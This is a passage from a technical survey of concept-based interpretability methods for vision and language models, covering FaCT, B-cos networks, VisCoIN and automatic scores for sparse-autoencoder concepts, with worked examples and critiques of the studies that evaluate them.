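When explanations used more concepts, people took longer and overlooked a larger share of the concepts present, but they predicted the network's choice about equally well. When asked which length they preferred, given how often each explanation was correct, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64.

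The paper recommends fewer than 32 concepts, and later work often cites this as a limit of human ability. But the study did not test longer lists and found no sudden drop in accuracy at 32. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites the study as showing that people were most accurate with eight concepts, and most of its own explanations have eight or fewer. Accuracy with eight was 1.6 percentage points higher than with 16, though, while individual participants' scores had a standard deviation of more than 20 points.

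The task was also harder than reading a typical explanation, because participants had to check every concept against the photograph themselves. ClassifSAE or the model of Schrodi and colleagues would show which concepts are active and how much each contributes. People may handle longer lists in that form, but they would be less likely to notice when a listed concept is not in the picture.

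## FaCT: concepts that the network computes with

An SAE is usually separate from the network it explains, so its explanation omits whatever it fails to reconstruct. *FaCT* (Faithful Concept Traces; Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the SAE inside an image classifier, so that later layers receive only the activations reconstructed from its concepts. The method can then exactly divide a logit among concepts and a concept's activation among pixels. For a photograph of a school bus, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit. An earlier concept for curves contributed 2.9% of the activation of a late-layer concept for wheels.

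For exact sums, FaCT needs a special kind of layer as well as an SAE inside the network, because an ordinary network has non-linear layers with constants between the concepts and the logit.

### Layers that act as a matrix

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, introduced a replacement for the weighted sum that an ordinary unit computes. For an input $x$ and weights $\hat w$ of length 1, a B-cos unit computes

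$$\hat w^{\top}x\;\lvert\cos(x,\hat w)\rvert^{B-1},$$

where $B$ is usually 2. Take the input $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. A unit with weights $(0, 1)$ has a weighted sum of 4 and a cosine of 0.8, so its output is 3.2. A unit with weights $(1, 0)$ gives $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$. Only a unit whose weights point exactly along the input reaches the maximum of 5.

For this input, the two units act as a matrix with the rows $(0, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0)$. Another input would give another matrix. But for any one image, every layer acts as a matrix, and multiplying these matrices gives a single matrix $W(x)$, so the whole network computes $y = W(x)\,x$.

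Ordinary ReLU networks come close to this. ReLU multiplies each value by 1 or 0, so for a given image these networks are also a matrix, plus a constant that comes from their biases. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, point out that the constant can't be attributed to any pixel and that the matrix is usually hard to interpret. B-cos networks have no biases, and their training encourages interpretable matrices. A unit can produce a large output only if its weights point the same way as its input, so raising the correct class's logit pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images. According to *B-cos GNNs* (2026), the matrix of a ReLU network generally lacks this alignment.

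A higher $B$ strengthens the pressure but can lower accuracy. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports 93.8% accuracy at $B = 1.25$ and 92.4% at $B = 2.5$ on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

### Exact sums

FaCT's SAE is a TopK SAE without biases in the encoder or the decoder. With encoder weights $E$ and concept directions $v_i$, it computes

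$$u=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ea)\big),\qquad \hat a=\sum_i u_i v_i .$$

The later layers act on $\hat a$ as a matrix. If $r$ is the row of that matrix for one class, the logit is

$$y=r^{\top}\hat a=\sum_i u_i\,(r^{\top}v_i),$$

so concept $i$ contributes $u_i\,(r^{\top}v_i)$. In an image, one also adds up the positions. An ordinary SAE leaves two further parts, from the decoder's constant and the reconstruction error. FaCT has neither.

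Suppose "wheel" and "yellow" have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a photograph has the code $(4, 3)$. A single B-cos unit with weights $(0.28, 0.96)$ computes the school bus logit. The weighted sum is 4 and the cosine between the code and the weights is 0.8, so the logit is $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$. Wheel contributes $0.8 \times 0.28 \times 4 = 0.9$ and yellow contributes $0.8 \times 0.96 \times 3 = 2.3$.

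The same reasoning applies from the concepts back to the pixels. ReLU and TopK only multiply a value by 1 or 0, so for a given image they are matrices too. Suppose the image has two pixel values, 1 and 0.5, and the steps up to the yellow concept together multiply them by the row $(2, 2)$. The pixels then contribute 2 and 1, which sum to yellow's activation of 3. If the encoder added a constant of 0.5, the activation would be 3.5, and 0.5 of it would not come from any pixel. B-cos networks also take the complement of each colour value as input, because a black pixel would otherwise consist of zeros and could never contribute.

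However, removing a concept changes the direction of $\hat a$, and therefore the matrix, so a concept's contribution is not the amount by which the logit would fall without that concept.

| Concept removed | New logit | Fall in the logit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Yellow | 0.3 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

A concept with a contribution of zero can still affect the logit. If the unit's weights were $(0, 1)$, the logit would be $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$, all of it from yellow. Removing wheel would raise the logit to 3, because wheel turns the activation vector away from the unit's weights. *SIC* (2025), which defends B-cos explanations as faithful, states the underlying assumption that the matrix, which depends on the input, is treated as fixed while explaining that input. The sums are exact for the original image, but they do not predict the logit if the image changes.

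Vision transformers are a partial exception because they add learned vectors to the input to mark each patch's position. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that part of the output then comes from these vectors instead of the pixels. This affects how a concept is divided among pixels, but not how a logit is divided among concepts in a later layer.

Language models allow a simpler version because the read-out from their last hidden vector is already linear. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) rebuilds this vector as a sum of known and unknown concepts and passes only the rebuilt vector to the read-out. The concepts' contributions to each word's logit therefore add up without B-cos layers.

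### Building it into trained classifiers

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used B-cos versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, all trained on ImageNet. They left the weights unchanged and trained SAEs with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts at several depths. They sampled the training vectors from image positions in proportion to each position's contribution to the predicted class.

Accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points compared with the same B-cos network without an SAE. The extra computation was small. DenseNet-121 took 108 to 112 seconds to process 50,000 images, up from 104.

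One concept responded to fox heads, which appear in two classes, and another to the eyes of many different animals. Others covered whole scenes, such as shorelines, which a method based on small crops would probably miss. The explanations can be long, since an image could activate up to 784 concepts in the last block of ResNet-50, with 16 at each of 49 positions. However, far fewer are needed to cover 80% of the positive contributions to one logit.

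### The C²-score

Earlier work checked whether a concept responds to the same thing in different pictures by comparing its heatmaps with people's outlines of object parts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that such outlines often lack the right part, so a consistent concept could fail the test. Their network had concepts for ship masts, helmets and grass, which nobody had outlined, and for the windows of a minivan, which the outlines did not separate from the rest of the car.

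Their concept-consistency score, or C²-score, replaces the labels with DINOv2, a vision model trained without them. For each concept, it takes these steps:

1. Compute the concept's heatmap on each image and scale it to sum to 1.
2. Compute DINOv2's feature vector for every pixel, using a second model to sharpen its coarse grid, and subtract the average vector of the dataset.
3. Average the feature vectors with the heatmap as weights. This gives one vector $e_I$ for image $I$, which describes what lies under the heatmap.
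4. Compare these vectors across images by their cosines, giving more weight to images where the concept is stronger.
5. Subtract the result for a random concept, which has a random heatmap on every image.

If $S_I$ is the concept's strength on image $I$, scaled so that all strengths sum to 1, the fourth step computes

$$\sum_{I\neq J} S_I\,S_J\cos(e_I,e_J).$$

Suppose three images have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The cosine is 0.8 between the first and second, 0.5 between the first and third, and 0.2 between the second and third. The sum counts each pair twice and comes to $2(0.12 + 0.05 + 0.012) = 0.36$. Three identical vectors would score only 0.62, because the formula leaves out each image's comparison with itself without rescaling the other weights. With ten equally strong images, the maximum is 0.9.

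The table compares FaCT's concepts with the single units of the same B-cos networks.

| Network and layer | Single units | FaCT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last block | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| DenseNet-121, third of four blocks | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-34 on CUB birds, third of four blocks | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34 on CUB birds, last block | 0.32 | 0.58 |

These are large gains, but the choice of images may explain part of them. The score uses the top 5% of the images that activate a concept, with a minimum of ten. A unit active on all 50,000 test images is therefore scored on 2,500 of them, while a concept active on 200 images is scored on only ten. Those ten will probably look more consistent, because the few strongest examples of a pattern are usually the clearest.

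FaCT also scored higher than CRAFT, but the difference may partly reflect the random baseline subtracted from each score. A random concept scored 0.0005 on all of ImageNet and 0.40 on average within a single class, because pictures of one class resemble each other. Subtracting 0.40 from CRAFT's scores corrects for this resemblance, but FaCT's scores are reduced by only 0.0005, even for concepts that respond to a single class. The same fox-head concept could therefore score about 0.4 higher as part of FaCT than as part of CRAFT.

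The score also depends on what DINOv2 represents as similar. If DINOv2 gave similar vectors to two things that people regard as different, a concept that mixed them would look consistent. A clear texture concept could score badly if DINOv2 mainly represented the objects that have the texture. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues leave open how well DINOv2 handles different kinds of concept, but they compared the score with people's ratings of late-layer concepts. The two rankings correlated positively for all 38 participants, with correlations above 0.4 for 33 of them and above 0.7 for 20. The paper does not report this comparison for early layers, where textures and simple shapes are more common.

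### Deleting concepts

The contributions add up exactly, but this doesn't guarantee that removing the largest ones affects the output most. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested whether it does by deleting concepts for 50 ImageNet classes. Deleting them in order of contribution made the top logit and overall accuracy fall faster than deleting them in order of Sobol index or saliency (the gradient alone). The advantage was largest in early layers.

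Neither alternative was very strong. The gradient leaves out a concept's strength. With thousands of concepts, the researchers could use only four sets of random combinations for the Sobol indices, compared with 32 in CRAFT, and each image still took more than 32,000 passes through the network. FaCT's main advantage over Sobol indices may therefore be that it doesn't need to estimate anything.

In early layers, deleting a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts were active on every image and contributed to every decision. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that they represent average activations, which an ordinary SAE can store in its biases. If so, removing the biases moved these averages from the biases into concepts that reveal little about any particular image. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, the collapse disappeared, and FaCT's ranking still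 did best.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* argues that deletion tests are unreliable in general. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly. It can also produce activations unlike any the network normally receives, and the network may respond to them unpredictably. This may partly explain the collapse in early layers, since the network had never received activations without their usual average.

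### Ratings by 38 volunteers

In the user study, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5. The study used 200 concepts from DenseNet-121, half from an early layer and half from a late one, and 60 single units for comparison. Each question showed the ten images that activated a concept most. For FaCT's concepts, only some participants also saw heatmaps of the pixel contributions.

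In both layers, participants found FaCT's concepts much more interpretable than single units. The heatmaps helped most with early-layer concepts, raising their ratings by about 0.5 points on average. According to Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' slides, ratings for the four concepts that gained most rose from 1.0 to 3.2, 2.0 to 3.8, 2.0 to 5.0 and 1.8 to 4.3. One of these concepts responded to upward-facing curves, which are hard to notice in ten photographs of different objects.

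The published comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of heatmaps because it covers only concepts that had scored 2.5 or lower without them. Only about four people rated each version of a concept, so some low scores were due to chance and would have risen with any new group of raters. The study also measured whether people felt they understood a concept, not whether they could recognise it in new images or predict the network's decisions.

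### A basketball photograph classified as volleyball

One photograph of a basketball game received a logit of 3.7 for volleyball and 3.0 for basketball. Ordinary B-cos heatmaps for the two classes did not clearly show why. FaCT found four concepts that contributed to both logits: the ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. A fifth contributed only to volleyball and a sixth only to basketball. The images that most strongly activated the jersey concept came from both sports.

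Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also applied CRAFT to the photograph. For each class, it produced a concept that looked like the floor, but it did not connect the two concepts. With FaCT, both logits are sums of contributions from the same concepts, so the gap of 0.7 between them is exactly the sum of the differences between each concept's two contributions.

The shared concepts explain why both logits were high, but not why the volleyball logit was higher. That depends on the differences between the concepts' contributions to the two logits, and the six concepts shown were selected from the 12 largest contributors to each logit. An automatic naming method labelled the two unshared concepts "volleyball" and "basketball", so they may do little more than restate the classes. The researchers did not test whether weakening any of the concepts would correct the mistake.

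### A different network

FaCT explains the rebuilt network rather than any existing network a person may have started with. An ordinary ResNet-50 must first be converted to a B-cos network. Arya and colleagues showed that much of this conversion leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but removing the biases and raising $B$ to 2 changes them, so the network needs further training. Converting a trained DenseNet-121 was 4.7 times faster than training a B-cos version from scratch. Inserting the SAE then changes the outputs again. Someone asking why an existing classifier made a mistake would therefore get an explanation of a similar network that might not make that mistake.

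Exact sums also do not make a concept understandable, since contributions along random directions would add up too. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that participants gave some of FaCT's concepts low ratings, and say they do not know whether a network without such concepts could be as accurate.

The concepts also vary between training runs. SAEs trained on the same layer of DenseNet-121 with different numbers of active concepts had a stability of 0.76 in an early layer and 0.70 in the last. Two versions of FaCT can therefore divide the same logit into different concept contributions, even though both sets add up to it exactly.

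### VisCoIN: showing a concept by changing the picture

*Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisCoIN, which also makes its predictions from learned concepts but shows what the concepts represent by generating images. A small network computes 64 or 256 concepts from the hidden layers of a trained ResNet50, and a linear layer computes the logits from these concepts. Another component translates the concepts into the input of an image generator, which redraws the photograph. Users can see what a concept represents by multiplying its activation by up to 4 and looking at what changes in the image. Increasing one concept that mattered for the bronzed cowbird made the bird's red eye larger.

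The linear layer makes each concept's contribution to the logit exact, as in FaCT. But the layers below the concepts are ordinary, so the pixels have no exact contributions. Accuracy was 79.4% on CUB birds and 79.9% on cars, compared with 80.6% and 82.3% for the original classifier.

A changed picture can show properties that a heatmap can't separate, such as an eye's size and its colour. The picture also depends on the generator, which may add features that usually occur together. In portraits of older people, strengthening one concept produced both squinting eyes and a beard. Parekh and colleagues measure consistency by how well a classifier can tell pictures with a strengthened concept from pictures without it, and VisCoIN scored 85.5% on faces. A concept that always changed the eyes and the beard together could score very well on this test.

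## Testing concept scores against human labels and edited images

Asking people to judge thousands of concepts is slow, so researchers usually score them automatically, as the C²-score does with DINOv2. Two studies tested how reliable these scores are, and both found serious problems with widely used ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE concepts with human labels and with edited photographs. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores with one another and with how well a language model could predict a concept's activations.

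### Scores for single concepts

A concept is monosemantic if it stands for only one thing. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured this by how similar the images that activate a concept are. A separate reference model turns each image into a vector. Let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine between the vectors of images $n$ and $m$, and $a_n$ the concept's activation on image $n$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The monosemanticity score is the weighted average

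$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m}.$$

Suppose a concept has activations of 1, 0.5 and 0 on three photographs, and the first two have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Every pair that includes the third photograph has a weight of 0, so the score is 0.8.

To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most activated one concept next to the 16 for another, and asked which set's images looked more alike and more focused on the same thing. They tested 1,000 pairs of concepts and collected three answers for each. When the two concepts' scores differed by less than 0.1, the majority chose the higher-scoring concept 56% of the time, little better than guessing. When the scores differed most, the majority chose it over 90% of the time.

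The monosemanticity score also depends heavily on the reference model. Single units of CLIP averaged 0.01 with DINOv2 as the reference and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) attributes this to some models giving all images similar vectors. In that paper's data, the average cosine similarity between two images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2, and 0.07 for DINOv3, and monosemanticity scores followed the same order. A score of 0.5 can therefore indicate a clear concept with one reference model but only chance similarity with another. Unlike the C²-score, the monosemanticity score does not correct for this baseline.

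The feature monosemanticity score, or FMS, has a similar name but requires labels. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, developed it for language models. A decision tree finds the concept that best predicts a label, with accuracy $A_0$. Removing that concept and searching again gives the accuracy of the next best one, $A_1$. Finally, the tree uses more and more concepts together, and $G$ is the average gain in accuracy over $A_0$. The score for one label is

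$$\mathrm{FMS}=\frac{A_0}{2}\big[2(A_0-A_1)+(1-G)\big].$$

A concept has an FMS of 1 if it predicts the label perfectly by itself, removing it reduces accuracy to chance, and adding other concepts to it doesn't improve accuracy. For one SAE trained on a Llama 3 model, the best concept had an accuracy of 0.75, removing it lowered accuracy only to 0.70, and adding other concepts to it raised accuracy by 0.21 on average. Its FMS was about one third.

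Low scores are harder to interpret, because an FMS near 0.25 can mean either that no concept is informative or that several concepts are moderately informative and can replace one another. If a label applies to half of the texts and every concept is useless, then $A_0$ and $A_1$ are both 0.5 and $G$ is 0, so the FMS is 0.25. The project page of Härle and colleagues lists an average of 0.27 for an ordinary SAE and 0.52 for one trained with the labels.

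### Matching concepts to labels

Klotz and colleagues start from photographs with human labels and look for the SAE concepts that correspond to each label. They reduce each concept to a list of ones and zeros, where 1 means that the concept is active on a photograph at all. They then compare this list with the label by the $F_1$ score,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the photographs with both the label and an active concept, $FP$ those with only an active concept, and $FN$ those with only the label.

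Suppose the label "striped belly" has the values 110110 for six photographs of birds. Concept A has the values 110000, so it is active on two of the four striped birds and no others. Concept B has the values 000111, so it is active on the other two striped birds and on one bird without stripes.

| Concepts | Active on | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 110000 | 0.67 |
| B | 000111 | 0.57 |
| A or B | 110111 | 0.89 |

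The two concepts match the label well only when combined. This can happen through feature splitting, where an SAE divides one concept into several. Klotz and colleagues therefore also match each label to a small group of concepts, counting the group as active if any member is active.

Trying every possible group would take far too long, so their procedure, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, builds the group greedily. It selects the concept that best matches the label, removes the photographs that concept covers, and then selects the concept that best matches the rest of the label. In the example, it selects A first, which leaves 000110, and then B. It stops when adding another concept no longer improves the group's $F_1$ or when the group reaches its maximum size, normally three.

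The rule for selecting the next concept matters because adding a concept can correct an omission but not a false alarm. If the dictionary also had a concept that was active on all six photographs, its $F_1$ would be 0.80, which is higher than A's, so a procedure that selects by $F_1$ would choose it first and then stop. Klotz and colleagues obtained better groups with $F_{0.5}$, which penalises false alarms more than omissions. It gives A a score of 0.83 and the always-active concept 0.71, so the procedure selects A, then B, and reaches an $F_1$ of 0.89.

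Taking the concepts with the highest individual scores works much worse than the greedy procedure, because those concepts tend to be redundant and add false alarms. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 concepts trained on COCO photographs, groups of up to ten concepts scored 0.40 with the greedy procedure and 0.16 with the simpler one. Klotz and colleagues corrected both scores for chance by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because larger dictionaries offer more opportunities for accidental matches.

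The matching ignores how strongly a concept is active. When Klotz and colleagues tried a greedy method that uses the strengths, its groups responded less well to edited images at almost all dictionary sizes.

### Editing one attribute at a time

A concept can match a label without depending on what the label describes. If striped birds usually sit on reeds, for example, a concept for reeds will match the label "striped belly" fairly well. To test whether a concept depends on the labeled attribute, Klotz and colleagues built pairs of photographs that differ only in that attribute.

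For birds, they gave the image generator Flux2 a photograph from CUB and a reference picture with the desired attribute, and instructed it to change only that attribute, for example from a solid to a spotted breast. This produced 2,933 usable pairs for 43 attributes. For COCO, which shows everyday scenes with several objects, they erased every instance of one kind of object. They generated 9,000 pairs this way and kept 2,534. A classifier had flagged most of the excluded pairs as doubtful, and nobody reviewed them.

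The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched groups respond correctly. The group for the added attribute should switch on and the group for the removed one should switch off. With $\Delta$ as the average change in a group's state, where 1 is on and 0 is off,

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Suppose that over 100 pairs, the groups for the added attributes switch on 40 times and off 10 times, while the groups for the removed attributes switch off 25 times and on 5 times. Then $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.3, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.2, and the TAPAScore is 0.5. The maximum score is 2 for birds but 1 for COCO, where the edits only remove objects. Because a group is either on or off, a concept that drops from strongly to weakly active counts as unchanged.

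The test probably still includes some bird pairs with faulty edits. A classifier flagged about half of the bird pairs for manual review, but in a later blind check, reviewers rejected about 11% of the pairs it had not flagged. A person checked every COCO pair in the final set.

Klotz and colleagues also checked whether groups for unrelated attributes stay the same after an edit. These groups switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO, which the researchers consider low. If the rate for birds holds for all 312 attributes in CUB, however, editing one attribute would switch about 65 unrelated groups. These changes don't necessarily inflate the TAPAScore, because changes in opposite directions cancel out, but they suggest that either the edits or the groups are less specific than intended.

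### Scores that an untrained SAE can pass

A useful score should at least be higher for a trained SAE than for one with random weights. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. The matching score was clearly lower for both baselines, and the TAPAScore fell almost to zero.

The monosemanticity score hardly changed on either dataset. FMS hardly changed on birds but separated the trained SAEs from the others on COCO. A third score, CKNNA, measures how well an SAE's codes preserve which images are neighbours in the original layer. It was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones, probably because a random transformation can keep similar images close together without separating any concepts.

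This comparison is somewhat unfair because the monosemanticity score and FMS were meant to describe single concepts, whereas Klotz and colleagues averaged them over a whole SAE, as they acknowledge. But researchers use such averages to compare SAEs, and the results show that a high average is weak evidence that the SAE learned anything during training.

### Better matches, worse responses to edits

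The main experiments used activations from CLIP and DINOv2, four SAE variants (TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU), and six dictionary sizes from 128 to 4,096 concepts. Groups of concepts chosen greedily consistently matched the labels better than single concepts. On birds, a linear classifier trained on the original CLIP activations still did much better than any SAE. A few SAE concepts therefore leave out much of the layer's information about these attributes.

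Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to edits. On COCO with CLIP, matching scores rose until the dictionary had about 500 to 1,000 concepts and then levelled off. The TAPAScore also rose at first, but then fell for the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and for JumpReLU at 4,096 concepts. On birds, the TopK SAE matched the labels best with 2,048 concepts, although its TAPAScore had peaked at a much smaller dictionary size and then dropped sharply.

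In a TopK SAE with 2,048 concepts, for example, the four images that most strongly activated the best match for "sports ball" were all of tennis, and one showed no ball. Such a concept matches the label well because tennis photographs usually contain a ball. But erasing the ball leaves the player, racket and court in place, so the concept may well stay active.

Klotz and colleagues also correlated the matching score with the TAPAScore across all variants and dictionary sizes. On birds, SAEs that matched the labels better generally responded better to edits. On COCO, the correlation was near zero for groups and negative for single concepts. Matching scores alone are therefore not enough to choose an SAE, at least for scenes with many objects.

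Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but the best size probably depends on the data and the network. With DINOv2, large dictionaries did less damage, and the Matryoshka SAE responded best to bird edits at the largest sizes. CUB has only a few thousand training photographs, and the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed new bird photographs less accurately as their dictionaries grew, a sign of overfitting. An SAE trained on millions of images might benefit from many more concepts.

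### What the labels leave out

Human labels cover only what someone thought to annotate, so they may miss the most important concepts, such as the skin lesion borders that one axis responded to in concept whitening.

The matching score averages over labels, not concepts, so a useful concept without a label does not lower it. But this also means the score leaves out most of a large dictionary. COCO has 80 kinds of object, and each is matched to at most three concepts, so the score covers at most 240 of 4,096 concepts. A high score shows that the dictionary has concepts for the labelled objects, but not whether the other 94% are meaningful. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of these represent backgrounds or simple visual patterns that still matter to the network.

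Labels can also be too specific. For "orange upperparts", three of the four strongest images showed birds that were orange underneath, so they counted as errors even though the concepts had detected the colour. The labels "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" can all match a single concept for yellow. If an edit changes only the head, that concept should stay active, which lowers the TAPAScore even though the concept is clear. Labels can be wrong too, as when a bird with a visibly striped breast lacked the label for it.

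Automatic labelling could extend the list. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to decide whether a concept is present in an image and another to mark its location, then trains part of an SAE to represent these concepts. The rest of the SAE learns without labels and captures whatever the list omits. Ding and colleagues also found meaningful patterns in this part, but only by searching through the images by hand, so evaluating unlabelled concepts remains a problem.

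The objection limits what a good matching score can prove, but it doesn't undermine the negative findings. If removing the ball from an image doesn't change the activation of the concept matched to "sports ball", that concept is a poor ball detector, regardless of what else is in the dictionary.

### Predicting activations from a description

The autointerpretability score needs no fixed list of labels, because a language model writes a description of each concept. Researchers first used it on language models, where the inputs are already text. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images as follows:

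1. Divide each image into a grid of 4 × 4 patches and have a captioning model describe the textures, shapes and colours in each patch.
2. Take the ten images that activate a concept most strongly. For five of them, give the language model Gemma the captions and the activation of each patch on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for the common pattern.
3. Give Gemma this description and the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation of all 160 patches.
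4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Gemma described one concept in an SAE trained on bird photographs as green vegetation, especially the textures and shapes of leaves and grass. The correlation between its predicted values and the real ones was 0.76. Gemma predicted 9 for several patches where the real value was 5, but such differences in scale don't lower the correlation as long as the values rise and fall together.

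The captions contain useful information. For one SAE, the average score was 0.35 with the correct captions and −0.01 after Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled them among the patches. But a clear concept can still score low if the caption omits the relevant detail, the grid cuts through an object, or Gemma describes the pattern badly. For example, a subtle curve could be obvious to a person looking at the pictures but impossible to recover from the captions.

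To compare the score with human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues gave 21 people nearly the same task for two concepts, tree branches and water. The participants saw the pictures instead of captions and rated each patch as low, medium or high. Sixteen of them gave usable descriptions.

| Concept | Gemma's correlation | Participants' average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

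Gemma did better than the average participant on both concepts. Chiaburu and colleagues also compared Gemma's correlation on each image with the participants' correlation, leaving out six images on which the concept was completely inactive. The two were moderately correlated (0.62), with a wide 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

This is only weak support for the score. Images on which people predicted the activations well also tended to be easier for Gemma, but the study tested only two concepts, both easy to name. It would take many concepts of varying quality to show that the score ranks concepts from clear to unclear as people would.

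### Scores that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 SAEs, combining three types of SAE with three vision models and three datasets. Each had 12,288 concepts. Besides the monosemanticity and autointerpretability scores, they computed three scores used in *Archetypal SAE*:

- **Out-of-distribution score:** 1 minus the cosine between a concept's direction and the closest real activation vector, averaged over all concepts. A value near 0 means that the directions resemble activations the network actually produces.
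- **Coherence:** the highest cosine, ignoring the sign, between any two concept directions. A low value means that all the directions are nearly perpendicular.
- **Connectivity:** the share of concept pairs that are active together on at least one image. Chiaburu and colleagues treat a high value as a sign of mixed concepts, but it can also mean that concepts combine freely, as "branches" and "water" might.

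Coherence is a much stricter measure than decoder orthogonality, which averages over all pairs. A single pair of copies among the 75 million pairs in these dictionaries raises coherence to 1.

The table shows the published results for each type of SAE, averaged over the nine combinations of vision model and dataset. The matching pursuit SAE picks 100 concepts one at a time, choosing whichever best fits the part of the activation not yet accounted for.

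| | L1 | TopK | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of concepts active | 50% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Variance explained | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| Out-of-distribution score (lower is better) | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Coherence (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Connectivity (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Monosemanticity score (higher is better) | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.006 |
| Autointerpretability score (higher is better) | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

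All three SAE types reconstruct the activations well, but their ranking depends on the score used. The matching pursuit SAE has the best autointerpretability score and the worst monosemanticity score. Across all 27 SAEs, neither score had a correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative, with the other or with any other measure.

Only three pairs of measures exceeded that threshold. SAEs with fewer active concepts had lower out-of-distribution scores, which is desirable, but also higher coherence. SAEs with higher coherence also had lower out-of-distribution scores. Chiaburu and colleagues regard the link between fewer active concepts and higher coherence as evidence against the usual assumption that sparse codes and nearly perpendicular directions go together. But the L1 SAEs differ sharply from both other types on all three measures, which could produce all three correlations even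 if the measures are not generally related.

The choice of SAEs weakens the study in other ways. The L1 SAEs had half of their 12,288 concepts active on each patch, so they used about 6,100 concepts to describe vectors of at most 768 numbers. The TopK SAEs used about 2,500, while most of Klotz and colleagues' SAEs used 32. When thousands of concepts are active at once, nearly every pair occurs together somewhere, which makes connectivity almost useless. It was exactly 1 for 23 of the 27 SAEs, so it varied too little to correlate reliably with anything.

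The monosemanticity scores have a separate problem because Chiaburu and colleagues used the formula as printed in Pach and colleagues' paper, which divides by the number of image pairs instead of their total weight. For the three photographs in the earlier example, this gives 0.13 instead of 0.8. Pach and colleagues report values up to 1.00, which fit the weighted average. The printed formula could practically never produce such values for concepts that are active on only a few images.

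This probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. Chiaburu and colleagues found averages from 0.0004 to 0.106, far below the earlier results, and attribute the difference to training on patches instead of whole images. Dividing by the number of pairs also gives higher scores to concepts that are active on many images, whether or not those images are similar. In the table, the monosemanticity score falls along with the share of active concepts. For DINOv2 on birds, it was higher for the layer's own units (0.060) than for SAE concepts (0.050), the opposite of what Pach and colleagues found for CLIP. The autointerpretability score, however, was higher for the SAE (0.35) than for the units (0.28).

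Filus and Pokuciński tested whether the monosemanticity score and a score of their own agree about individual concepts, which comparing averages over whole SAEs would not show, even with a corrected formula. Their score needs no reference model because it compares the sets of concepts that the SAE activates on two images. The correlation between the two scores across concepts exceeded 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs trained on DINOv3, but it was less consistent for CLIP. Together with Pach and colleagues' user study, this suggests that the monosemanticity score can help find the clearest concepts within one SAE, if the reference model stays the same and does not give all images similar vectors. The score's average over all of an SAE's concepts is a much less reliable guide to which SAE to use.

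## Testing learned concepts against random ones

Klotz and colleagues found that an untrained SAE matched trained ones on some automatic scores for images. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding comparison on language models. They trained SAEs normally but kept one part at or near its random starting values. If these SAEs score nearly as well as fully trained ones, a good score can't show that training found the network's concepts.

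### Known concepts that SAEs missed

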